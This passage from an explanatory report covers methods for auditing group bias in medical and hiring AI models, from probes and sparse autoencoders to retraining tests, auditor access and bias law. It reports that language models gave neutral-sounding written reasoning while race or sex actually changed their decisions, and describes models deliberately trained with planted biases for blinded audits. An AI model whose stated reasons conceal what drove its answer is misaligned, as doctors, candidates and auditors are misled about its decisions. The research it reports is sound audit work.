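In a skin-disease model, by contrast, weakening the encoding of age did not consistently change the gap in performance between younger and older patients. The model strongly encoded age and was much worse at recognising acne in older people. Acne patients in its training data were almost 19 years younger on average than the other patients. An auditor could easily have concluded from this that the model was using age as a shortcut. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes of the gap, such as acne looking different in older patients or being harder to learn from few examples.

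The correlation for acne was −0.18 (*p* = 0.07), close to the −0.22 for the original effusion data, which Brown and colleagues count as a shortcut because its *p*-value was 0.02. The acne result therefore does not rule out a weak shortcut. The method can detect a shortcut but cannot measure how much of the gap it causes, and most outside auditors cannot train 125 networks.

### Does the improvement last in a new hospital?

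In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from one Boston hospital, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four group attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three seeds.

Networks that encoded a group more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age when identifying X-rays with nothing wrong, 0.71 for race when detecting pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex when detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Gaps between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 reached 30 percentage points. These correlations suggest, but do not prove, that the encoding caused the gaps, because a setting that weakens the encoding can also change what the network learns about disease.

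Several training methods could nearly close the gaps at the original hospital. In one of them, *adversarial training*, a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the main network's activations, while the main network is trained to make that prediction fail. Overall AUROC stayed about the same, but smaller gaps in error rates often came with larger gaps in calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual disease rates.

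Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were accurate in Boston were usually accurate elsewhere, but a small group gap in Boston did not guarantee a small gap elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak.

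In a separate example, a network trained on CheXpert to recognise X-rays with nothing wrong had almost the same false positive rate for women and men on CheXpert images. A false positive in this task means telling an ill patient that nothing is wrong. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

A hospital that can't test a network on its own patients has to choose one using the developer's data. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the network that encoded the least group information led, on average, to smaller gaps between groups on other data than choosing the network with the smallest gap on the developer's data. Adversarial training also did best of the six methods. They report a *p*-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the difference between the two ways of choosing, but it appears to come from 1,000 resamples of only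 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. The advantage is probably real on average but far less certain for any particular hospital.

### A gap that removing race did not narrow

In 2026 a study in South Korea separated encoding, use and the group gap in the same networks. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, applied six pretrained networks to 230,697 X-rays from the Boston hospital. They used regression to estimate the part of each activation that a patient characteristic could predict, subtracted it, and retrained a linear classifier to find ten conditions. The drop in AUROC measured how much the classifier had depended on that characteristic:

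| Characteristic | Probe's AUROC | Drop in AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex is a real example of information that networks encode but barely use. Heart failure was harder to read from the activations than sex, but removing it caused a performance drop at least ten times as large. Across 24 characteristics, how strongly a characteristic was associated with the conditions explained about half of the variation in these drops.

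Removing race barely changed the classifiers' racial gap. The difference in AUROC between the best- and worst-served of four racial groups was 0.071 before the researchers removed race and 0.070 after. Removing heart failure and an irregular heartbeat widened it to 0.079. Some of this gap may be noise, because the smallest groups have few cases of some conditions and the measure always compares the highest and lowest scores. The average AUROC across conditions was similar for all four groups, ranging from 0.752 to 0.767.

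Mottez and colleagues' X-ray model had its largest gap between racial groups and its smallest between the sexes. When they probed the model for group information, they found the reverse order, with an AUROC of 0.93 for sex, 0.82 for age and 0.77 for race.

These results seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, but the experiments differed. Yang and colleagues retrained whole networks, while Kim and colleagues removed only information that a linear formula could capture. A small neural network could still predict sex from the altered activations with an AUROC of 0.97, and race with 0.91, so a more flexible classifier might have used the remaining information.

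The studies also used different measures. Kim and colleagues tested whether removal narrowed gaps in AUROC, so they could have missed an effect on error rates, which Yang and colleagues measured. In Network 2, for example, removing information about sex stops the network from missing the ill woman, but the AUROC is perfect for both sexes before and after the removal.

### Finding and changing a concept in a language model

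A probe can only look for something the auditor has labelled. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to split activations into separate concepts without labels. It converts a list of activations **h** into a much longer list **z**, in which nearly every number is zero, and then rebuilds the original:

**h** ≈ *W***z** + **b**,

where the matrix *W* and the vector **b** are learned. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding **h** accurately from as few non-zero numbers as possible. Each position in **z** is called a *latent*. Researchers guess what a latent stands for by reading the text that makes it largest.

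Finding a latent for race shows only that the model encodes race. To test whether the model uses the latent, researchers change its value, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the model. *Steering* increases the value, and *ablation* sets it to zero. If the output changes, the model can use the latent.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, ran hospital discharge summaries through two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion weights. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for the latents that best predicted whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries stated the patient's race. A single latent reached an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It activated strongly on phrases such as "African American" and on conditions more common in Black patients, but also on mentions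 of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

The researchers then asked the models whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. Increasing this latent raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Increasing the latent for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger.

This shows that the models connect a concept of Black identity with aggression and that the connection can affect their answers, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. Ahsan and Wallace chose a steering strength that gave a high share of "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent, so if the latent had any effect, it was bound to be large.

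Ablation gave mixed results. When the models invented patients with a given condition, they made too many of them Black:

| Condition | Black patients, unchanged model | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the race latent set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

In more realistic tasks, the researchers changed only the stated race in patient records and medical cases. The change had a statistically significant effect in all five combinations of model and task. But setting seven to nine race latents to zero changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by less than 3% and hardly reduced the racial difference. An instruction to ignore race reduced the difference in four of the five combinations.

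The paired test had already shown that race affected the answers, so the ablation here missed the models' use of race. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the models spread information about race more widely in complex tasks and mix it with medical concepts. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores race, because the researchers may have removed the wrong latents or too few of them.

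### Removing race and sex from hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had more success with a simpler method. They gave language models real résumés, with the names changed to suggest a different race or sex, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

With short, artificial prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. The differences always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The difference between Black and white candidates grew from 2 to 11 points in Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion weights. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic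 and Google showed similar effects.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes a related weakness of simple tests. Language models always gave the same rating to candidates who differed only in demographic group. But they also gave the same rating to candidates who differed only in something like a hobby, so the equal ratings are weak evidence of how the models treat race.

To test for use, Karvonen and Marks needed weights, so they worked with four open models. At each layer, they calculated the average activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction **u**, which they scaled to a length of 1. They then changed every activation list **v** to

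**v** − (**v** · **u** − *m*)**u**,

where *m* is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about one group average 3 along this direction and texts about the other average 1, every text now gets a value of 2. Averaging *a* and *b* in the earlier example is the same operation with a midpoint of zero. They did the same for sex.

This usually reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. The directions came from artificial scenarios, so they were not tailored to the résumés. They also worked when the names did not indicate race. Some models favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown or Emory. The same edit removed most of that difference. This result makes race the most likely explanation for the difference, although college membership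 can suggest other things too.

The edit usually did little other damage. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point in two of the models, but by 3.7 points in the smallest. The results show that the models acted on information about race and sex, but they don't show where in the network this happened, because the edit changed every layer.

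### Neurons for treating groups equally or differently

In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied ablation to a different kind of concept in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*. They asked language models when it is fair to treat groups differently. One question was whether anyone should try to raise the number of Black or white university teachers. The benchmark's answer is yes for Black teachers, because they are underrepresented. For sewing machine operators, the answer is neither group, because representation is fairly balanced.

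The researchers gave a model each question twice, once with a label calling for equal treatment and once with a label calling for attention to group differences. They compared the activations and picked the 100 neurons in each layer that responded most strongly to each label. Ablating the "difference" neurons lowered scores on questions where groups should be treated differently by an average of 17.11%. Ablating the "equality" neurons lowered scores on the other questions by 34.89%. Ablating the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

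These neurons represent a principle of fairness rather than group membership, so the study does not show whether a model discriminates against anyone. The researchers also picked the neurons separately for each question, based on how they responded to a label in the prompt, so switching them off may partly cancel the label's effect.

### Written reasoning did not mention race or sex

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and an auditor can check that reasoning for bias without needing the weights. In both the hiring and the clinical experiments, the bias did not appear in the written reasoning.

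Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of three commercial models for references to race or gender, in settings where the models' decisions were measurably biased. Neither a keyword search nor a reading by GPT-4o found any. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason. Changing the candidate's apparent race or sex reversed its decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning mentioned neither in any of those cases. The models gave neutral-sounding justifications instead.

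Ahsan and Wallace found the same in the belligerence experiment. The steered models usually wrote that the patient was Black, because the prompt required them to state a race first, but none of their explanations for the risk rating contained a word such as "Black" or "racial". In one example, the model switched its answer from "no" to "yes" and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and medication. A doctor reading that explanation would have no reason to suspect that race had changed the answer.

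Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable for problems a model can solve only by working through the steps. Résumé screening is different, because a model can give a plausible reason for either decision. The two studies cover few models, and newer models may behave differently. But reasoning that never mentions race is not evidence that race had no effect.

### Gaps without a group concept

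Probes, steering and ablation work best when a network represents a group and uses that representation. The hiring models did this, so removing one direction per attribute nearly closed the gap.

A network that has learned too little about a group does not necessarily contain a concept of that group. For example, a probe might or might not find sex in the activations of the heart-attack model that relies on chest pain. Either way, removing sex would leave the women's scores low, because the model never learned that nausea can indicate a heart attack. The acne model may be another example.

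Removing group information can even make such a gap worse. If a disease looks different in men and women, a network may need the patient's sex to apply the right rule. Brown and colleagues similarly argue that ignoring the group could reduce accuracy for conditions that are more common in one group.

An auditor who already knows about a gap could instead train a probe to detect the disease in the badly served group. If this probe does much better than the network's own final layer, the network had learned the relevant signs but gave them too little weight, as Izmailov and colleagues found in their bird classifier. If it does no better, the network may never have learned those signs, or the group may be so small that it has too few cases to train a good probe.

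### Blinded searches for a planted bias

The fairest test of these methods would be to secretly plant a group bias in some models but not others and see how often auditors find it. A limited literature search found no test that counted how many human auditors discovered a planted group bias.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) comes closest, with an AI agent as the auditor. The researchers trained medical question-answering models to have a demographic bias. They told the agent only that the model might or might not be biased. After investigating, the agent had to give a verdict of biased, clean or inconclusive and describe any bias in its own words. Another AI model graded that description against the true one. For the racial bias, the researchers also added random ethnicities to ordinary questions, so that a mention of ethnicity alone would not reveal the bias.

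But the agent started with ten of the model's answers, and three showed the bias. Two more came from the same kind of question with the demographic detail swapped. A real auditor would have to find such cases first. If a bias affects one question in 1,000, ten questions picked at random have a 1% chance of including an affected one. The set-up therefore tests whether the agent can recognise a bias from examples, which is much easier than finding one.

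A planted bias is also easy to measure when an auditor knows where to look. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* reports that when the researchers added a disparity of 0.5 to a model's decisions, their output test measured 0.48.

Success with planted biases may not carry over to natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers usually plant hidden behaviours by briefly retraining a model on a narrow set of examples. Results can depend heavily on how they do this, and it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours also helps find natural ones. A model retrained to respond to a patient's race also has the kind of group concept that probes and steering can detect, which a naturally biased model may lack. Researchers could instead train a model on too few examples of heart attacks in women and ask auditors, without mentioning sex, whether it is safe to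 use.

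## Tracing a gap to the choice that caused it

An auditor can show that a network misses more ill women than ill men and still not know why. The most reliable way to find out is to retrain the network with one design or training choice changed and measure the gap again. Outside auditors can rarely do this, because it takes the training data, the code and a lot of computing power.

### One gap, several possible causes

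Suppose a model misses 20% of women with pneumonia and 10% of men. Any of these could be the reason:

- The training data include few women with pneumonia.
- Doctors overlooked pneumonia in some of the women, so their training labels are wrong.
- The architecture loses faint signs of pneumonia that are more common in women.
- A penalty on large weights keeps the weights for those signs too small.

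The two error rates could be the same whichever choice caused the gap, but the remedies differ. For example, weakening the penalty would not help if the architecture had already lost the signs.

Causes can also work together. In the earlier ridge regression model with two blood markers, a group's weight depends on its share of the data divided by the strength of the penalty. Doubling a small group's share therefore has the same effect on its weight as halving the penalty. Neither the data nor the penalty can be singled out as the real cause, but the effect of a weaker penalty is still well defined.

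*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) describes 30 types of bias, which can enter at any stage from data collection to deployment. It uses *internal validity* to mean how far a model's behaviour can be attributed to intended design choices rather than to confounding factors. An audit of one finished model's outputs has very little internal validity in this sense, however precisely it measures the gap.

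### The retraining test

To test whether a design choice causes a gap, a developer can take these steps:

1. Train the network several times as usual, with a different random seed each time.
2. Change one choice, keep the data and everything else the same, and train the network several more times.
3. Measure the gap in every network on the same test patients.
4. Compare the change in the average gap with the variation between seeds.

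Here are invented results for two networks. In each case the developer removed the weight penalty and measured the gap in false negative rates, in percentage points:

| | Gap with the penalty, five seeds | Gap without it, five seeds | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 9, 11, 10, 12, 8 | 5, 7, 4, 6, 3 | 10 and 5 |
| Second network | 4, 15, 9, 6, 16 | 1, 10, 2, 9, 3 | 10 and 5 |

Removing the penalty halves the average gap in both networks. The standard error of the change is

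√(*s*₁²/*n* + *s*₂²/*n*),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the gap across seeds, with and without the penalty, and *n* is the number of runs of each version. It is 1.0 point for the first network and 3.0 for the second. With five runs of each version, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.3 standard errors either side of the estimate. The interval for the 5-point reduction is therefore 2.7 to 7.3 points in the first network and −2 to 12 in the second. The penalty almost certainly contributes to the first network's gap, but the second network's whole improvement could be noise.

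Suppose the second developer then trains 20 more networks of each version, and the average gaps are 8.1 and 7.9 points. The reduction is now 0.2 points, with an interval of about −2.9 to 3.3, so the penalty has little or no effect and the original 5 points were mostly chance. A developer who trained only one network of each version could have seen the gap fall from 16 points to 1, or rise from 4 to 10. The developer would need about 15 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point effect in a network this unstable.

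These intervals reflect the randomness of training but not of which patients are in the test set. If the test set contains only 40 ill women, training more networks will not make up for the shortage. Testing many design or training choices also produces false alarms, just as testing many groups does.

Changing only one choice can be hard. For example, a network without a weight penalty may overfit unless the developer also stops training earlier. Keeping the stopping time fixed isolates the effect of the penalty, while adjusting it better shows what a competent developer would have built without the penalty. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they can produce different results. The effect of one choice can also depend on another, as with the face recognition architectures whose ranking changed with the loss function. The developer should report each group's error rate along with the gap,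 in case the gap shrank because the error rate for men rose.

It also matters which part of a system the seeds affect. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports tests of a method for correcting bias in a vendor's early warning system, repeated with 20 seeds. In every run, the correction for residency altered 706 predictions, all for people in the international group, because the method treats the smallest group as disadvantaged regardless of the seed or the model's errors. The seeds affected only a small substitute model inside the correction method, so the tests don't show how much the gap would change if the vendor retrained its own system.

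Developers can use the same approach to test whether the data caused the gap, keeping the design fixed and changing the examples or labels. *On the Cause of Unfairness* (2023) uses influence functions to estimate how the gap would change if training examples had come from another group or had different labels, which takes less computation than retraining for each change. The most important estimates are worth confirming by retraining.

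### What each level of access permits

| The auditor has | What the auditor can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The size of the gap, given group labels and true diagnoses | Why the gap exists |
| Weights | Whether the network encodes and uses group membership | How a different design would have turned out |
| Training data and code | Whether a group is scarce, which labels look doubtful, which settings the developer chose | How much any of these contributed to the gap |
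| The means to retrain as well | The effect of each choice the auditor tests | The effect of choices that nobody thinks to test |

Auditors need less access to test some design choices than others. An auditor who receives the model's scores can try a different decision threshold without having the weights. An auditor who has the uncompressed weights can compress the trained network and see whether the gap changes.

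Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than access to a model's outputs. A model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, and a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased. Output tests also give little guidance on how to fix a problem. With the code, data and training settings, auditors can trace a problem to the developer's decisions. Having the settings can also save them a lot of work, because finding ones that train a network well can take weeks or months.

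In the classification that Casper and colleagues use, access to weights alone does not let an auditor evaluate the training data or the development methods. A supplier that hands over its weights but no training records has therefore not given an auditor enough to trace a gap to a design choice.

One reply is that outputs are the best evidence of what a system does. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that only the trained model shows how the deployed system behaves, because neither the data nor the training procedure fully determines that behavior. They therefore treat access to outputs as the minimum for an audit, with more access where the question requires it. Output tests also require fewer resources, and auditors can reuse them when the architecture changes.

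Cen and Alur also take confidentiality seriously, because they consider the training procedure probably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial model. Wide access could also expose private data or security weaknesses. But they give an example of what output tests can miss. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking system gave an emoji reaction five times as much weight as a "like", which spread emotional content. The company did not detect the resulting problems until 2019. An earlier audit of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify that weighting.

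In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access helps. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes between two groups' average predictions, and trained other networks to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 of the classifier's answers. If the estimating network was large enough, using more answers reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the classifier's internal activations reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

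This is good evidence that an auditor measuring a gap should usually ask for more cases before asking for activations. The classifiers had only five inputs and the data were artificial, so the exact figures will not carry over to hospital systems. More importantly, Goyal and colleagues did not test access to training data or weights, or the task of finding a gap's cause. Their result is compatible with Casper and colleagues' because measuring a gap and explaining it take different evidence. A developer trying to hide a bias can make some checks uninformative, and Goyal and colleagues found that access to internals helped much more with detecting manipulated answers than with measuring a gap.

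### Retraining without giving away the model

Casper and colleagues propose several ways to protect a developer's secrets. Auditors could run their analyses through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or work on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. They could also write their tests using a mock model and mock data, then have the developer run them on the real ones. Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors already work under similar restrictions.

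*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise recommends output access as a minimum and secure environments for anything more sensitive. One such environment is a secure enclave, protected hardware that lets two parties run a test without revealing the model or the test to each other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

A simpler arrangement might be enough for the retraining test. The auditor would specify the change and the seeds, the developer would train the networks, and the auditor would query each one. The data and code would never leave the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that auditors can check some claims only with access to systems other than the one the company will deploy, and the retrained networks would be such systems. The auditor would still need to confirm that the developer had trained them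 as agreed.

Testing four suspected choices with five seeds each takes 25 training runs, including five of the original version. If an X-ray network costs $200 to train, the test costs $5,000, which is little compared with the cost of running a hospital system. If a language model costs $1 million to train, the same test costs $25 million, and hardly anyone will pay for it.

### Checkpoints, model suites and logs

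A *checkpoint* is a copy of a network saved during training. In the retraining test, a developer could train each version once and estimate the noise from its checkpoints, as Ganesh and colleagues did with small networks. They calculate that testing 50 checkpoints from one run instead of the final networks from 50 runs cuts the computing about 50-fold.

Their networks went through the data 300 times. Large language models often train on most of their data only about once, so they have no comparable series of epochs. Checkpoints also can't replace retraining the network with the choice changed, because a saved copy of a network trained with a penalty doesn't show what the network would have been like without one. The exception is stopping time, which a developer can test directly by measuring the gap at each checkpoint.

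Saved copies can also rule out causes. If the gap was just as large before the developer pruned the network, pruning did not create it. Saved copies give weaker evidence that a particular choice did cause the gap. A gap that appears halfway through training might be due to a change in the learning rate at that point, or to a pattern that the network happened to learn then.

Some researchers publish sets of models so that others don't have to train them. Ganesh and colleagues describe one such set, by Sellam and colleagues, of 25 copies of BERT trained from scratch with only the random seed changed. A company building a hiring tool on BERT could adapt each copy with and without a particular setting and see whether the setting changes the gap consistently. This costs far less than training BERT 25 times. Sellam and colleagues found so much variation between copies that they questioned the value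 of common methods for reducing bias. In a separate study of clinical text, Amir and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from such methods after accounting for randomness in training.

A suite is direct evidence only about the models in it. If a supplier trained its own architecture on private X-rays, the 25 copies of BERT are a reason to expect variation between seeds, but they don't show how large that variation would be.

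Training logs are the easiest record to keep. They can list every setting, when the developer changed it, and how the loss changed during training. They can also show if the developer trained, say, 40 networks and submitted the one with the smallest measured gap. In that case, the gap would probably be larger in new patients. A log records only what the developer did, so an auditor can use it to decide which choice to test, but still has to run the test to learn whether that choice caused the gap.

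Checkpoints and logs are more useful for explaining one particular network. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what would happen if a developer reshuffled the data and retrained from how each training example affected one existing model. A similar distinction applies to group gaps. In the invented results above, the penalty did not explain the second network's gap on average, yet one run had a gap of 16 points. A regulator who wants to know whether the training method is sound should look at the average over many runs, but a patient misdiagnosed by the network from that one run may want to know what happened in it. If the developer saved the last few checkpoints and the order of the data, someone could replay the final epoch in other orders and see whether the gap persists.

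### The case for studying training

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers rely too much on repairing finished models. When the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied without changing the model. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to ask why a model developed such a bias during training. They set out three increasingly difficult goals: predicting a model's behaviour before training ends, correcting training while it is under way, and designing a procedure that reliably gives the desired result.

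Some researchers think work on fairness has hardly begun to trace gaps to the choices that caused them. They say fairness researchers mostly measure bias after a model is trained and then try remedies by trial and error, and that those studying gender bias have yet to build on the published model suites. In one simple problem they describe as unsolved, a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as official statistics report. Matching that proportion in the training images is not enough, and no known training method produces the intended result.

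The best evidence offered that developers could predict group gaps in advance comes from other properties of models. Developers can already predict a language model's final loss fairly well from its size and computing budget. Partly trained copies of a model are also better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting which texts the finished model will memorise. Group gaps may be harder to predict, because changing the order of the training data can change them while barely affecting the loss.

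Biderman and colleagues concede that short-term repairs are often necessary. A hospital that finds a dangerous gap today should change the threshold or stop using the model, without waiting for a theory of training. The retraining test also works without a theory. A theory would help most with models that are too expensive to retrain, for which developers currently have little more than checkpoints and guesswork.

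### What the law requires

Three well-known sets of rules, in the European Union, the United States and New York City, deal with group bias. None of them requires a developer to retrain a model to find out which design choice caused a gap.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering design. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to check their training, validation and test data for possible biases and take suitable measures against them. These checks focus on datasets, so they could miss a gap like the one in the balanced FairFace experiment. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires developers to document their key design choices and the reasons for them. An inspector could therefore read why a developer used a weight penalty, but the developer would not have to show what the gap would have been without it.

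Most of this does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products, which in the original Act included many medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

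The amendment also makes it easier to measure some gaps. European law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health records, although not age or sex. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that developers and users of any AI system may now process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary. Previously, this was allowed only for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, says that companies may use sensitive data only if artificial or anonymised data would be inadequate. They must also secure the data, limit its reuse and delete it after correcting the bias. Deletion protects patients, but it could make it harder to measure the gap again after a model is retrained, when the gap may have changed.

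In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule on "patient care decision support tools" under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. As issued, it prohibited hospitals and other health organisations that receive federal money from discriminating through such tools. From May 2025, it also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Later amendments or court rulings may have changed these duties.

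An X-ray network does not take race as an input, even if a probe can predict race from its activations, so a hospital could easily leave the network off that list. The general ban on discrimination would still apply. The duties also fall on the organisation that uses the tool, which may have access only to its outputs and be unable to retrain it.

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must examine the software before its first use and every year afterward, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit. According to Cen and Alur, the audit must report how often the software selects people, or how it scores them, by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. It must also report *impact ratios*. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for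 women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

These figures do not compare error rates, because they leave out which candidates were suitable for the job. An employer could also change the ratio by moving the selection threshold, without changing the model. The auditor is not allowed to guess a missing race or sex, so the comparison excludes people who did not state theirs. Because the law schedules audits by date, a supplier that retrains its software a month after an audit might not have to publish new figures for another eleven months.
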